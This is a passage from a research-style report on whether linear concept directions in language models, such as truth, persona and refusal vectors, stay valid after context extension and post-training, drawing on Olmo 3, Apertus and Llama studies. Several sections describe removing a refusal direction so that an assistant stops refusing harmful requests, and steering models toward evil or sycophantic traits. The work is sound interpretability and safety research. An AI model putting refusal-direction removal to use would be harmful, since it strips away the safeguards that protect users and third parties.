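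Varshney checked the formula against simulations in 11 settings and found a maximum error of 0.0015. (Varshney's version has a 4 where this one has a 2, because its n counts the examples in both estimates together.) Varshney also measured how strongly harmful and harmless prompts differ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Depending on the layer, ‖v‖² was 0.7 to 2.4 times tr(S), compared with 1/64 in the example above, so estimates from separate sets of 128 prompts per class had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994. But harmful requests and everyday instructions are easy to tell apart, since they also differ in subject and style. A subtler concept could have a much lower ceiling, so a reported cosine is hard to interpret without the number of examples and their spread.

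### Correcting a measured cosine

Noise and rotation both lower the cosine, and their effects multiply. If the true old and new directions have a cosine of c, and the two estimates have ceilings r_old and r_new, the measured cosine m is about c√(r_old · r_new). Solving for c gives

c ≈ m / √(r_old · r_new)

For the team's measurement, c ≈ 0.45/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.90, an angle of 26 degrees.

The team can estimate each ceiling without knowing v or S. It divides the examples of each class into two random halves, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine h between them, then averages over many such splits. Because each half has only n/2 examples, h is lower than the ceiling for n. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it:

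r = 2h/(1 + h)

In the example, h is 0.33 and r is 0.50. Both formulas come from psychological test theory, where they apply to correlations. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses them to compare how irrelevant context changes the answers of different models. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to concept directions, judging a cosine against its split-half ceiling instead of 1.

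The correction works only if the old and new directions are estimated from different statements. If the team runs the same 128 statements per class through both models, much of the sampling error is the same in both and no longer lowers the cosine. Suppose extension turns v by 26 degrees and changes nothing else in the activations. The measured cosine would then be 0.95, and dividing by 0.5 would give an impossible 1.9. Shared error can also make a rotation look smaller than it is. If v had turned by 60 degrees, the measured cosine would still be 0.75. The team can avoid both problems by estimating the old direction on one half of the statements and the new direction on the other half. The two split-half cosines then serve as the ceilings without the Spearman–Brown step.

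Each checkpoint needs its own ceiling, because further training may make the activations noisier. Varshney followed this rule in a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. With 89 prompts per class, the refusal direction in a 4-bit copy of the Qwen model had a cosine of 0.965 with the original direction. Directions estimated from split halves within the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random splits. Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. The test probably understates the evidence, because the old and new directions came from the same prompts. In an 8-bit copy, the cosine with the original was 0.9999, so the test detected no rotation.

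### What a true angle costs

A rotation can be statistically clear and still do little harm. Let u be the old unit direction, u′ the new one and c their cosine. If the team removes u from a model that now represents the concept along u′, the part that survives is

u′ − cu

Its squared length, 1 − c², is also the fraction of the concept that remains along u′. That fraction is 19% at a cosine of 0.9, 51% at 0.7, and 7% for Varshney's 4-bit model.

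A probe loses much less. The figures in the table apply when the class averages in the new model are 4 standard deviations apart, the activations vary equally in every direction, and the frozen probe's threshold is correctly placed.

| True cosine | Angle | Concept left after removing the old direction | Accuracy of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0% | 97.7% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 97.1% |
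| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | 84.1% |

At a cosine of 0.7, the old probe is right 92% of the time, but removing the old direction leaves half of the concept in place. A team that tested only the probe would not notice the incomplete removal. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so actual probes may do better or worse than the figures in the table. In the earlier formality example, a probe failed although the truth direction had not moved.

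Adding a vector falls between the two. If the old steering vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the new direction, its component along that direction is 70% of its length, and its perpendicular component is 71%. Scaling the vector by 1.43 restores the intended component but also increases the perpendicular one, which may have side effects.

### Why a low cosine does not prove loss of function

These losses apply if the model uses exactly the direction u′, but it often responds to only part of a vector. For example, if later layers depend on only the first of three coordinates, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

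Real steering vectors can behave much like this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how a model infers a fact that its training data only implies. In one task, Gemma 3 12B saw inputs and outputs of a Python function under a random six-letter codename, then had to say what the function was. Training a single vector, added wherever the codename appeared, was enough to teach the model this. In early layers, a simpler vector also worked well: the average activation on the function's real name minus that on the codename. Yet the trained vectors had very low cosines with this simpler vector, and fairly low cosines with each other when training started from different random seeds. Some of the disagreement probably arose because each run began with a random vector and training didn't penalize parts that had no effect.

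Nguyen and colleagues also found that vectors built in different ways can have similar effects even when the cosine between them is low. On GPQA, directly optimised vectors had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with difference-of-means vectors, close to the random baseline, but their effects were comparable. The evidence is most convincing on MMLU, where the effect in Gemma-3 12B was large. All four construction methods raised mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. A moderate cosine didn't guarantee an effect, either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering did almost nothing on two of the three datasets.

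Two directions can have similar effects when used to steer a model but differ in how well they detect a concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared probe directions with directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, and ReFT, which edits the activations. Across 11 tasks and four models, the probe directions had average cosines of about 0.01 to 0.05 with the fine-tuned ones, yet all the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe directions identified concepts with 96% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 71% for LoRA, 69% for ReFT and 66% for random directions.

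The steering part of that result is weaker than it looks because all three methods adjusted the steering strength for each input. Hsu and colleagues found that with this adjustment, even random directions scored 72% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 87% for the probe directions. At a fixed strength, random directions scored 32% and probe directions 65%. Adjusting the strength for each input could therefore make an old vector seem to have survived extension when almost any vector would have worked. Comparisons of old and new vectors should use fixed strengths.

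*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that many geometrically different vectors produce the same outputs, so behaviour does not identify a single direction. This is a reason to test function directly after context extension, but cosines are still useful. Most of the low cosines above come from comparing different methods or random starts within one model. The difference of means has no random start, so if the team uses it with enough examples in both checkpoints, a low corrected cosine means that the activations have changed. The cosine does not show whether the change affects anything the model uses. The prompt format also has to stay the same, because changing it can alter a persona vector even within one model.

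### Separating new rotary settings from new weights

Testing the earlier predictions requires three models: the original, a copy with the new rotary settings but no further training, and the extended model. A fourth can combine the extended model's weights with the old rotary settings, because those settings are part of the model's configuration. A fifth, trained on as many tokens as the extended model but only on short texts, shows how much a direction moves under ordinary further training.

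| Model | Weights | Rotary settings | What a change from the original reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Old | |
| Untrained copy | Old | New | Rescaling alone |
| Reverted copy | New | Old | The changed weights alone |
| Extended model | New | New | Both together |
| Short-text control | Old, then trained on short texts | Old | Ordinary further training |

The reverted copy can reveal changes that cancel. Suppose the difference of means is (2, 0) in the original, (2, 1) in the untrained copy, (2, −1) in the reverted copy and (2, 0) in the extended model. Comparing only the original and extended models would show no change, even though rescaling turned the direction by 27 degrees and the weight changes turned it back. The old vector would still match the direction in the extended model, but it would be 27 degrees off if someone ran the new weights with the old settings on short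 prompts. Results from the untrained and reverted copies explain where a change came from, but they don't predict how a finished model will behave, because neither copy runs with the settings its weights were trained for.

The control takes the most compute of any part of the experiment and is probably the most important. If the truth direction turns by 20 degrees in the extended model and by 18 in the control, context extension accounts for little of the rotation. If the control turns by only 3 degrees, the cause is the new rotary settings, the long documents or both. A second control, trained on short texts with the new settings, would separate the two effects. All the training runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same learning-rate schedule. Repeating one run with the data in a different order would show how much the angle varies by chance.

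The experimenter would run the same short statements, matched for length between the classes, through each of the five models and record activations at the same layer and token. They would estimate the old direction from one half of the statements and each new direction from the other half. They would then test whether any rotation matters by using frozen and retrained probes and by steering at several fixed strengths. If it does, they can use the same activations to fit a map from the old model to the new one.

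### Which released models suit the experiment

The 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* is the best candidate. Its developers released checkpoints from before, during and after extension, which could show whether a direction moves abruptly at the start or drifts throughout. They applied YaRN only in the layers with full attention and trained on 50 billion tokens. About 66% of the data came from the previous training stage's mix, which is also public, so an experimenter could train the short-text control on it. Training the control would take roughly 1,500 hours on an H100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak speed, or about $3,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour.

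Olmo 3 has confounds as well. The other 34% of the data consists of long scientific documents, some with synthetic exercises inserted, so the subject matter changed along with the length. The developers also began to block attention between separate documents packed into one training sequence. The average mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during extension, while MMLU stayed at 66.9, so a direction related to mathematics might move because the skill declined. Because these are base models, they suit tests of truth and sentiment better than tests of refusal. The final weights of the 32-billion-parameter version are an average of three checkpoints from the end of the run, so any one of the three would suit an experiment better than the average.

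The UltraLong models are more suitable for testing refusal and persona vectors because Xu and colleagues started from a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three versions had the same amount of extension training but used YaRN scaling factors of 128, 256 and 512. If rescaling moves a direction, the direction should move further as the factor increases. The instruction tuning after extension is a serious confound, especially for refusal, because it trains the behaviour being tested. The checkpoint from just before that tuning would be a much better endpoint. The starting model also already had a window of 128,000 tokens, so the comparison can't show what happens when a model's context is first extended.

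Two older models built on Llama 3 8B do start from a short context window. ProLong reached a window of 512,000 tokens after training on 41 billion tokens, and Gradient reached about a million after 1.4 billion. Both went through several stages of extension and then instruction tuning. In Xu and colleagues' tests on standard short tasks, ProLong averaged 40.8 and Gradient 37.4, compared with 61.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gap is wide enough to suggest broad damage, even though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct isn't the model they started from. A concept direction that moved in either model might have moved because of that damage alone.

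## Comparisons of models before and after context extension

No published study appears to have run an experiment like the one just described, and only one seems to have measured concept directions of any kind before and after context extension. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to find out when in training a model first represents character traits. The last two checkpoints happen to come from just before and just after the model's context extension.

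For truth and sentiment, the closest evidence comes from pairs of different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a linear map fitted on neutral text to transfer both directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance possible in the new model, while the steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Transfer should be easier between checkpoints from before and after context extension, because both derive from the same weights. But probing and steering results could still differ, and the persona study tested only steering.

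### The extension pair in Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues list their last three checkpoints at 5.93, 6.03 and 6.08 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* describes 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion of mid-training and 50 billion of context extension, which give the same running totals. The mid-trained 7B model came from a single run rather than an average of several, so the extension almost certainly started from the weights in the 6.03-trillion-token checkpoint.

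Olmo 3 is a fairly mild test of rotary rescaling, because only its full-attention layers, a quarter of the total, use YaRN. In the other layers, a token can attend only to the 4,096 tokens before it. The persona vectors come mostly from layer 16, and if the full-attention layers are evenly spaced, an activation has passed through only four rescaled layers by that point.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They had each checkpoint continue short texts about a character called Alex, using 100 prompts that gave Alex the trait and 100 that gave Alex its opposite. For example, a text might describe Alex as malicious or kind, then put Alex in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. A second language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed both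 tests. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sides, averaged over the generated tokens.

For steering, they rescaled the vector to a fixed fraction, usually half, of the average activation length in the model being steered. They added it while the model continued 20 neutral prompts, ten times each, and measured the effect as the average rise in the trait score compared with no steering. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels had effects close to zero, so the measured effects are specific to the traits.

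All of these texts are short, at most 64 generated tokens after a brief prompt, so the tests isolate the effect of changing the model from the effect of input length. The comparisons below are this report's own reading of tables from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who did not set out to study context extension and who group the last three checkpoints together as mid-training.

### Steering effects before and after

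The table shows how strongly each checkpoint responded to its own persona vector. The last column is Instruct, the finished assistant, which the developers trained from the extended model.

| Trait | End of pre-training | Before extension | After extension | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 19.01 | 10.72 | 16.47 | 19.36 |
| Sycophantic | 30.44 | 36.15 | 16.21 | 20.14 |
| Impolite | 31.96 | 42.15 | 38.09 | 20.60 |
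| Humorous | 8.92 | 5.66 | 5.25 | 8.59 |

All four vectors still worked after extension. The effect rose by about 6 points for the evil vector, fell by 4 for impolite and barely changed for humorous. It fell by 20 points for sycophantic, to less than half its original size.

The effects also changed between earlier checkpoints, across 13 steps (11 for humorous) in which the context length stayed the same. The evil effect changed by more than it did during extension in 6 of the 13 steps, the impolite effect in 8, and the humorous effect in all 11. Only the drop for sycophantic was unusually large, and even that effect changed by more in two earlier steps. For example, it rose from 7 to 42 between 210 and 415 billion tokens, then fell to 22 by the next checkpoint.

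Many of those steps come from early training, when a model changes fast, so mid-training may be a fairer comparison. Mid-training used twice as many tokens as the extension and changed the model's abilities far more, raising the average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. It also changed the steering effect more than extension did for every trait except sycophancy.

Noise could account for much of the movement. In a separate test of evil vectors at the final checkpoint, the effect had a standard deviation of 26.5 points across individual answers. With 200 answers, the standard error of the average is at least 1.9 points, and it could reach 5.9 if the ten answers to each prompt are very similar. The standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is then between 2.6 and 8.4 points, though using the same prompts at both would lower it and noise in the vectors themselves would raise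 it. The 6-point rise for evil is therefore no evidence of a real change. The average effect was also 11.2 points in the separate test but 16.47 in the main results, although both appear to use the same checkpoint, trait and type of prompt.

The drop for sycophantic is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the direction rotated, because the model changed along with the vector. The extended model might respond less to any sycophancy vector, or its unsteered answers might already be more sycophantic, leaving less room for steering to increase sycophancy. Settling this requires testing both vectors in the same model.

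### Old and new vectors in the same model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with three assistants trained from the extended model. The developers made the first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the second by training the first on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the third, Instruct, by applying reinforcement learning to the second. A vector extracted before extension works in these assistants only if it survives both the extension and this post-training, while one extracted after extension has to survive only the post-training. The table also shows the effect of a vector extracted from the assistant itself.

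| Assistant | Trait | Vector from before extension | Vector from after extension | Assistant's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Evil | 12.43 | 24.04 | 32.32 |
| SFT | Sycophantic | 7.26 | 9.79 | 41.52 |
| SFT | Humorous | 4.90 | 6.41 | 23.27 |
| DPO | Evil | 7.58 | 12.62 | 17.18 |
| DPO | Sycophantic | 8.71 | 7.70 | 26.07 |
| DPO | Humorous | 0.86 | 3.17 | 11.04 |
| Instruct | Evil | 7.88 | 11.30 | 19.36 |
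| Instruct | Sycophantic | 7.09 | 7.11 | 20.14 |
| Instruct | Humorous | 1.84 | 1.15 | 8.59 |

The old and new vectors for "sycophantic" worked about equally well. In Instruct, their effects differed by 0.02 points. The large drop in the previous table therefore probably came from a change in how the base model responds rather than from an outdated vector.

Evil is the only trait for which the newer vector was clearly better in all three assistants. The vector taken just before extension had 52 to 70% of its effect. A simpler explanation than extension rotating the evil direction is that the vector from just before extension was a poor estimate. An even older vector, from the end of pre-training, scored 19.30, 9.80 and 8.03 in the three assistants, better each time than the one from just before extension. If extension had rotated the direction, the oldest vector should also have done worse,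 unless mid-training had rotated it the opposite way. The vector from just before extension also had the weakest effect of the three in its own checkpoint. The results from the three assistants aren't independent confirmation, because they all compare the same two vectors.

The impolite vectors point the other way. The one from before extension scored 29.20 in the SFT model, and the newer one 20.01. In the DPO model they were nearly equal, at 10.68 and 10.30. (The table leaves this trait out because the tests of the assistants' own impolite vectors used a different layer and strength.)

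Post-training weakened the vectors' effect much more than context extension did. In Instruct, the sycophantic vectors from before and after extension both had only 35% of the effect of Instruct's own vector. Some of this gap may come from the prompts, since the assistants work in a chat format and the base models continued stories about Alex. Still, a team that moves a vector from a base model to an assistant has more reason to worry about post-training than about context extension.

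A new vector isn't always better than an old one, though. The SFT model's own impolite vector raised its score by only 2.52 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the vector from before extension raised it by 29.20. The difference in layer and strength could explain part of this gap. A model trained on polite answers may also be a poor source of the impolite text the method needs.

The most informative test would steer the extended base model with the vector from before extension, with no post-training in between, and compare the effect with that of the model's own vector at several strengths. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the extended base model with every earlier vector, but they plotted the results as averages over groups of checkpoints, and the late-training group mixes vectors from before and after extension. They ran their experiments on a single A100 GPU and have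 released their code, so the missing comparison would be easy to run.

### What the cosines add

The angles between checkpoints show a similar pattern. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each persona vector with the one from the final, extended model. The cosine was about 0.3 for the earliest usable checkpoints and rose steadily. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout and grew closer over time, and the last few lay close together. Extension is the last step between checkpoints, and the paper describes no abrupt change there. It also gives no noise ceiling, so sampling error could mask a small rotation during extension.

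Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists from very early training to the finished assistant, but their results support this better for some traits than for others. A sycophantic vector taken after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the way through pre-training, raised Instruct's score by 4.71 points, about two thirds of the effect of the final base model's vector. The evil vector from the same checkpoint raised it by 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which is statistically significant but too small to be useful for steering. No impolite vector taken before about 3 trillion tokens had a significant effect on Instruct. Long training can evidently make a persona vector useless, even if 50 billion tokens of extension did not.

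The type of prompt matters at least as much as the checkpoint. For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from short dialogues and from longer stories, all in the final base model. The vectors from the three formats had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each raised the evil score on every format. The story vector did better on dialogues than the dialogue vector, at 25.5 points compared with 18.8. Cosines between formats were also below 0.5 in Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. By contrast, replacing the language model that filtered the texts left the cosine at 0.93 or above for every trait. Switching formats between checkpoints could therefore produce an angle of more than 60 degrees even if the model hadn't changed.

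A persona vector can change between checkpoints even when the prompts are the same, because each checkpoint writes its own examples. Truth directions, by contrast, usually come from fixed statements. As pre-training progresses, the evil characters Olmo writes more often hurt people for pleasure. A difference of means over these texts will shift towards sadism even if the model represents every kind of evil exactly as before. Running the same set of continuations through both checkpoints would remove this problem. This would be a sensible precaution when studying context extension, since training on long scientific documents could easily change how a model writes.

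### A likely second pair in Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their study on Apertus 8B, which seems to supply another extension pair. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens with a context length of 4,096. They then extended it to 65,536 tokens in four steps, doubling the length each time and raising the RoPE base to 12 million by the end. The extension used another 225 billion tokens. (*Olmo 3* describes it as part of the final pre-training phase, but Apertus's own developers describe a separate stage with its own settings.)

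The persona study used vectors from the 15-trillion-token checkpoint to steer the released base model, which is evidently the context-extended one. According to the model card of a later version, *apertus v1.5 8b*, its context of 262,144 tokens is four times that of the original release, which puts the original at 65,536 tokens.

Here, a vector from before extension was applied directly to the extended base model, with no post-training in between. The strengths in the table are fractions of the average activation norm.

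| Trait | Strength before extension | Effect before extension | Strength after extension | Effect after extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.2 | 11.64 | 0.2 | 26.25 |
| Impolite | 0.15 | 21.64 | 0.15 | 24.23 |
| Evil | 0.5 | 31.99 | 0.2 | 13.96 |

The sycophantic and impolite vectors worked at least as well in the extended model as in the model they came from. The evil vector also worked, but its effects in the two models aren't comparable because the strength fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

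This is the most direct evidence that steering vectors survive context extension, and it comes from a larger extension than Olmo's. The context grew by a factor of 16 instead of 8, the training was more than four times as long, and the developers used a larger RoPE base instead of YaRN. But without a vector extracted from the extended model itself, we can't tell whether the old sycophantic vector, at 26 points, worked as well as a new one would have, or only half as well.

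Vectors from still earlier checkpoints give a rough idea of how directions drift. Of the 15 that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried in the released model, those from 15 trillion tokens had the strongest effects for both sycophancy and impoliteness. Those from 13.1 trillion tokens scored 18.25 and 21.30, respectively. This pattern would be expected if directions drift slowly and the most recent vector is the least out of date. Evil is an exception, since a vector from 6 trillion tokens scored 19.88, 6 points higher than the most recent one.

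The effect of steering towards sycophancy also changed in opposite directions, more than doubling after context extension in Apertus but falling by more than half in Olmo 3. The tests differed slightly, since the extended Apertus was steered with the vector from before extension, while each Olmo 3 checkpoint was steered with its own. Even so, these results give little support to the claim that context extension in itself makes models easier or harder to steer towards sycophancy.

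Both models were extended gently, using mostly data similar to what they had seen just before. About 70% of the Apertus mix came from the last phase of pre-training. Olmo's developers chose a mix with 34% long documents after a trial of 10 billion tokens, in which it lowered scores on short tasks by 0.8 points. Raising the share to 66% lowered them by 2.5 points. Training on mostly long documents may therefore change a model's behaviour on short prompts more, and perhaps its concept directions too.

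Researchers could use Apertus 1.5 to test whether concept directions drift gradually or move at particular context lengths, because its developers extended its context in four steps. *Apertus 1.5* lists between 37 and 39 billion tokens from the same short-text source for each step of the 8-billion-parameter model. If the developers release a checkpoint from every step, researchers could compare the steps with that part of the data nearly constant. The training mix also contains images, which would be a new confound.

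### What happens to attention heads

There is more before-and-after evidence on attention heads than on concept directions, and it also suggests that extension preserves much of what was already in the model. Most of it concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text into the answer. To find them, researchers hide a sentence, called the needle, in a long document and ask the model about it. A head gets a point when the model produces a token from the needle and the head attends most to that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies in this way, so a head that copies 6 of 20 scores 0.3. Heads that score above 0.1 usually count as retrieval heads.

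*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B, which has a context of 4,000 tokens, to a version extended to 80,000. The extended model used the same set of retrieval heads, which suggests that these heads form during pre-training and that later training reuses them.

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the process in much more detail in Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model from Tencent. They extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by raising the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million and training on 200 billion tokens. At six points in the run, they ranked all attention heads by retrieval score and compared the top 30 with those at the previous point.

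| Stretch of training (tokens) | Top 30 heads kept | Rank correlation over all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

The model has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 30 would share about one, far fewer than the 24 that were kept. But the comparisons cover only neighbouring points, and small losses can add up. In the worst case, if a different head dropped out each time, 17 of the original 30 would be left at the end.

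The top 30 changed fastest during the first 20 billion tokens, or about 1,250 steps at 16 million tokens per step. If concept directions follow the same pattern, they would jump soon after the rotary settings change, and one checkpoint saved early in the extension would be more useful than several saved near the end.

Extension also adds retrieval heads. Liang and colleagues found that the number of retrieval heads rose during training, as did the scores of the original heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports the same in models with 600 million parameters. Over 8 billion tokens of long-context training, the average number of retrieval heads grew from 4 to 7 in models with heads of size 128, and from 5 to 6.3 in models with heads of size 512. Every head that counted as a retrieval head before the training still did afterwards.

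Stable heads are only weak evidence that concept directions are stable. Attention builds part of every concept direction, so the old directions would have been less likely to survive if extension had changed the functions of most heads. But a retrieval score depends only on where a head attends, not on what it writes to the residual stream. Suppose that a head copies a word by adding (1, 0) to the stream before extension and (0.6, 0.8) afterwards, because training has changed its output matrix. Its contribution has turned by 53 degrees, but its retrieval score is the same because it still attends to the right word.

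The score also doesn't measure how strongly a head attends. If the weight on the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the head still scores its point as long as that word still gets the most attention, but it adds only half as much of the word's content to the residual stream. In the earlier example of two heads that build a truth direction together, halving one head's contribution turned the direction by 18 degrees.

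Retrieval heads are also a small minority, and they may have little to do with most concepts. Thirty heads are 3% of those in Hunyuan-A13B. The sentiment of a one-line review or the truth of a sentence about a city depends on other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, and on the MLPs. Long-context training should protect retrieval heads more than any other part of the model, but this protection doesn't extend to heads that no long-document task needs. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) starts from the idea that training on artificial long texts works to the extent that a model learns to adapt its retrieval heads.

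In the Hunyuan run, the model found the needle almost every time after 20 billion tokens and every time after 50 billion. By then, its set of top retrieval heads had largely stopped changing, but the probability it gave to the correct answer kept improving until about 150 billion tokens. Something other than the choice of heads was still changing, possibly including the directions in which those heads write.

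An experimenter could test the link directly in the Olmo 3 pair by running the same short statements through both checkpoints, recording what each attention head adds to the residual stream, and measuring how much of it lies along the old truth direction. If the same heads contribute the same amounts, stable heads explain the stable direction. If the contributions change but the direction stays the same, something else explains it, such as later layers that compensate for the change.

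## How truth, sentiment and refusal directions fare under other fine-tuning

Developers of open models usually release both a base model and an assistant made from it by post-training, so researchers can compare concept directions before and after post-training without training anything themselves. The assistant starts from the base model's weights, just as a context-extended model starts from the original model's weights, so a joint rotation of all the axes is unlikely in both cases. In Llama 3.1, the base model and assistant also have the same rotary settings, because Meta extended the context before it finished the base model.

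Post-training, however, teaches specific behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, so it acts directly on what a refusal direction measures. Context extension mostly continues next-token prediction on documents, few of which contain a refused request. Post-training is therefore probably a harsher test of refusal directions than context extension is. It may be too mild a test of truth and sentiment directions, because it doesn't change the rotary angles and so can't show what happens when new angles disturb the attention heads that connect "not" to the word after it.

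### Truth directions carry over to the assistant

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with two assistants trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT. Different developers made Tülu 3 SFT, using supervised fine-tuning alone. The truth direction was the difference between the mean layer-12 activations for true and false statements, taken at the last token of each short statement. For each test, they estimated the direction on five sets of statements and scored it on a sixth, so it had to work on a new subject as well as in a new model.

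They also steered each model with the vector after showing it a statement followed by "This statement is:", and measured how far the vector moved the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. The table gives the results for the Instruct model.

| Test statements | Instruct's own probe | Base model's probe | Instruct's own vector | Base model's vector |
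|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The old probe averaged 93.2% accuracy and the new one 92.7%, and the steering effects differed by at most 0.04. Results for Tülu were even closer. In Mistral 7B, the base model's probe was at most 0.16 points less accurate than the Instruct model's own, and its steering vector was never weaker. The base and post-trained truth directions also had high cosine similarity, so the similar results came from similar vectors.

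A frozen probe can even become more accurate after post-training. On the city statements, the base model's probe was right 81% of the time in the base model and 96% in Instruct. Since the probe was unchanged, the gain must come from the activations, which evidently separate true from false statements more cleanly in Instruct.

In a related experiment, Du and colleagues copied activations from one model into the other partway through a run to test whether the second model could use the fact they encoded. Copying from the base model to the assistant nearly always worked, but copying from the assistant to the base model often failed. Post-training apparently added new ways of representing facts and kept the old ones usable. Transfer from base to assistant is also the more useful of the two for a team that wants to apply tools built for an older model to a newer one.

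All six sets in the table contain plain affirmative statements. Du and colleagues had negated versions of two of them ("The city of [city] is not in [country]") but used those only to find where the model stores facts. The truth results therefore don't cover negated statements, which rotary rescaling seems most likely to affect.

### Refusal directions mostly don't

Du and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They removed each direction while an assistant answered 100 harmful requests and added it while the assistant answered 100 harmless ones, then counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

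| Assistant | Harmful requests: untouched | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests: untouched | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had at most 11% of the native direction's effect. In Qwen, it had 37% of the native effect on harmless requests and 89% on harmful ones. Du and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a failure too, but that fits only the harmless requests. Qwen is a very small model, and the score counts only stock refusal phrases, so a garbled reply would count as a non-refusal. Removing a random direction from the same model would show whether the 0.13 score is specific to the base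 direction.

Du and colleagues chose the best layer and token for each model separately. For Llama, they used the fourth-last token of the prompt in the base model and the last token in Instruct, and the two models also had different prompt formats. Some of the very low cosine between the two Llama refusal directions may come from these differences rather than from post-training. Both Gemma directions came from the same position, the last token at layer 23, and the base direction also failed in Gemma.

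The base direction was also a weak refusal direction even in its own model. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered that only to 17%, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. It is therefore unclear whether post-training rotated a refusal direction, since the base model may not have had one.

### Why the assistant's direction shows up in the base model

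An earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four assistants and looked for them in the corresponding base models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each base model and computed the cosine between every activation and the assistant's direction. The cosines were high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the assistants themselves. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction rather than creating one from nothing.

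Both findings can be true because the two teams transferred directions between models in opposite ways. Arditi and colleagues read the base model along the assistant's direction, while Du and colleagues steered the assistant with the base model's direction. An example with two axes shows how reading can succeed while steering fails. Suppose that only the first axis will control refusal after post-training. In the base model, harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 3), so most of the difference is about something else, such as subject matter. Post-training strengthens the first component, and the difference becomes (6, 1).

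Along the assistant's direction, harmful requests in the base model score about 1.5 higher than harmless ones, so the direction looks as if it was there all along. But the cosine between the two directions is only 0.47. Removing the base direction from the assistant turns its difference of (6, 1) into

(6, 1) − 0.9 × (1, 3) = (5.1, −1.7)

which leaves 85% of the refusal signal in place. Adding the base vector to a harmless request moves it by 1 along the refusal axis, where the assistant's own vector would move it by 6. The example also predicts that the assistant's vector should work in the base model, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did.

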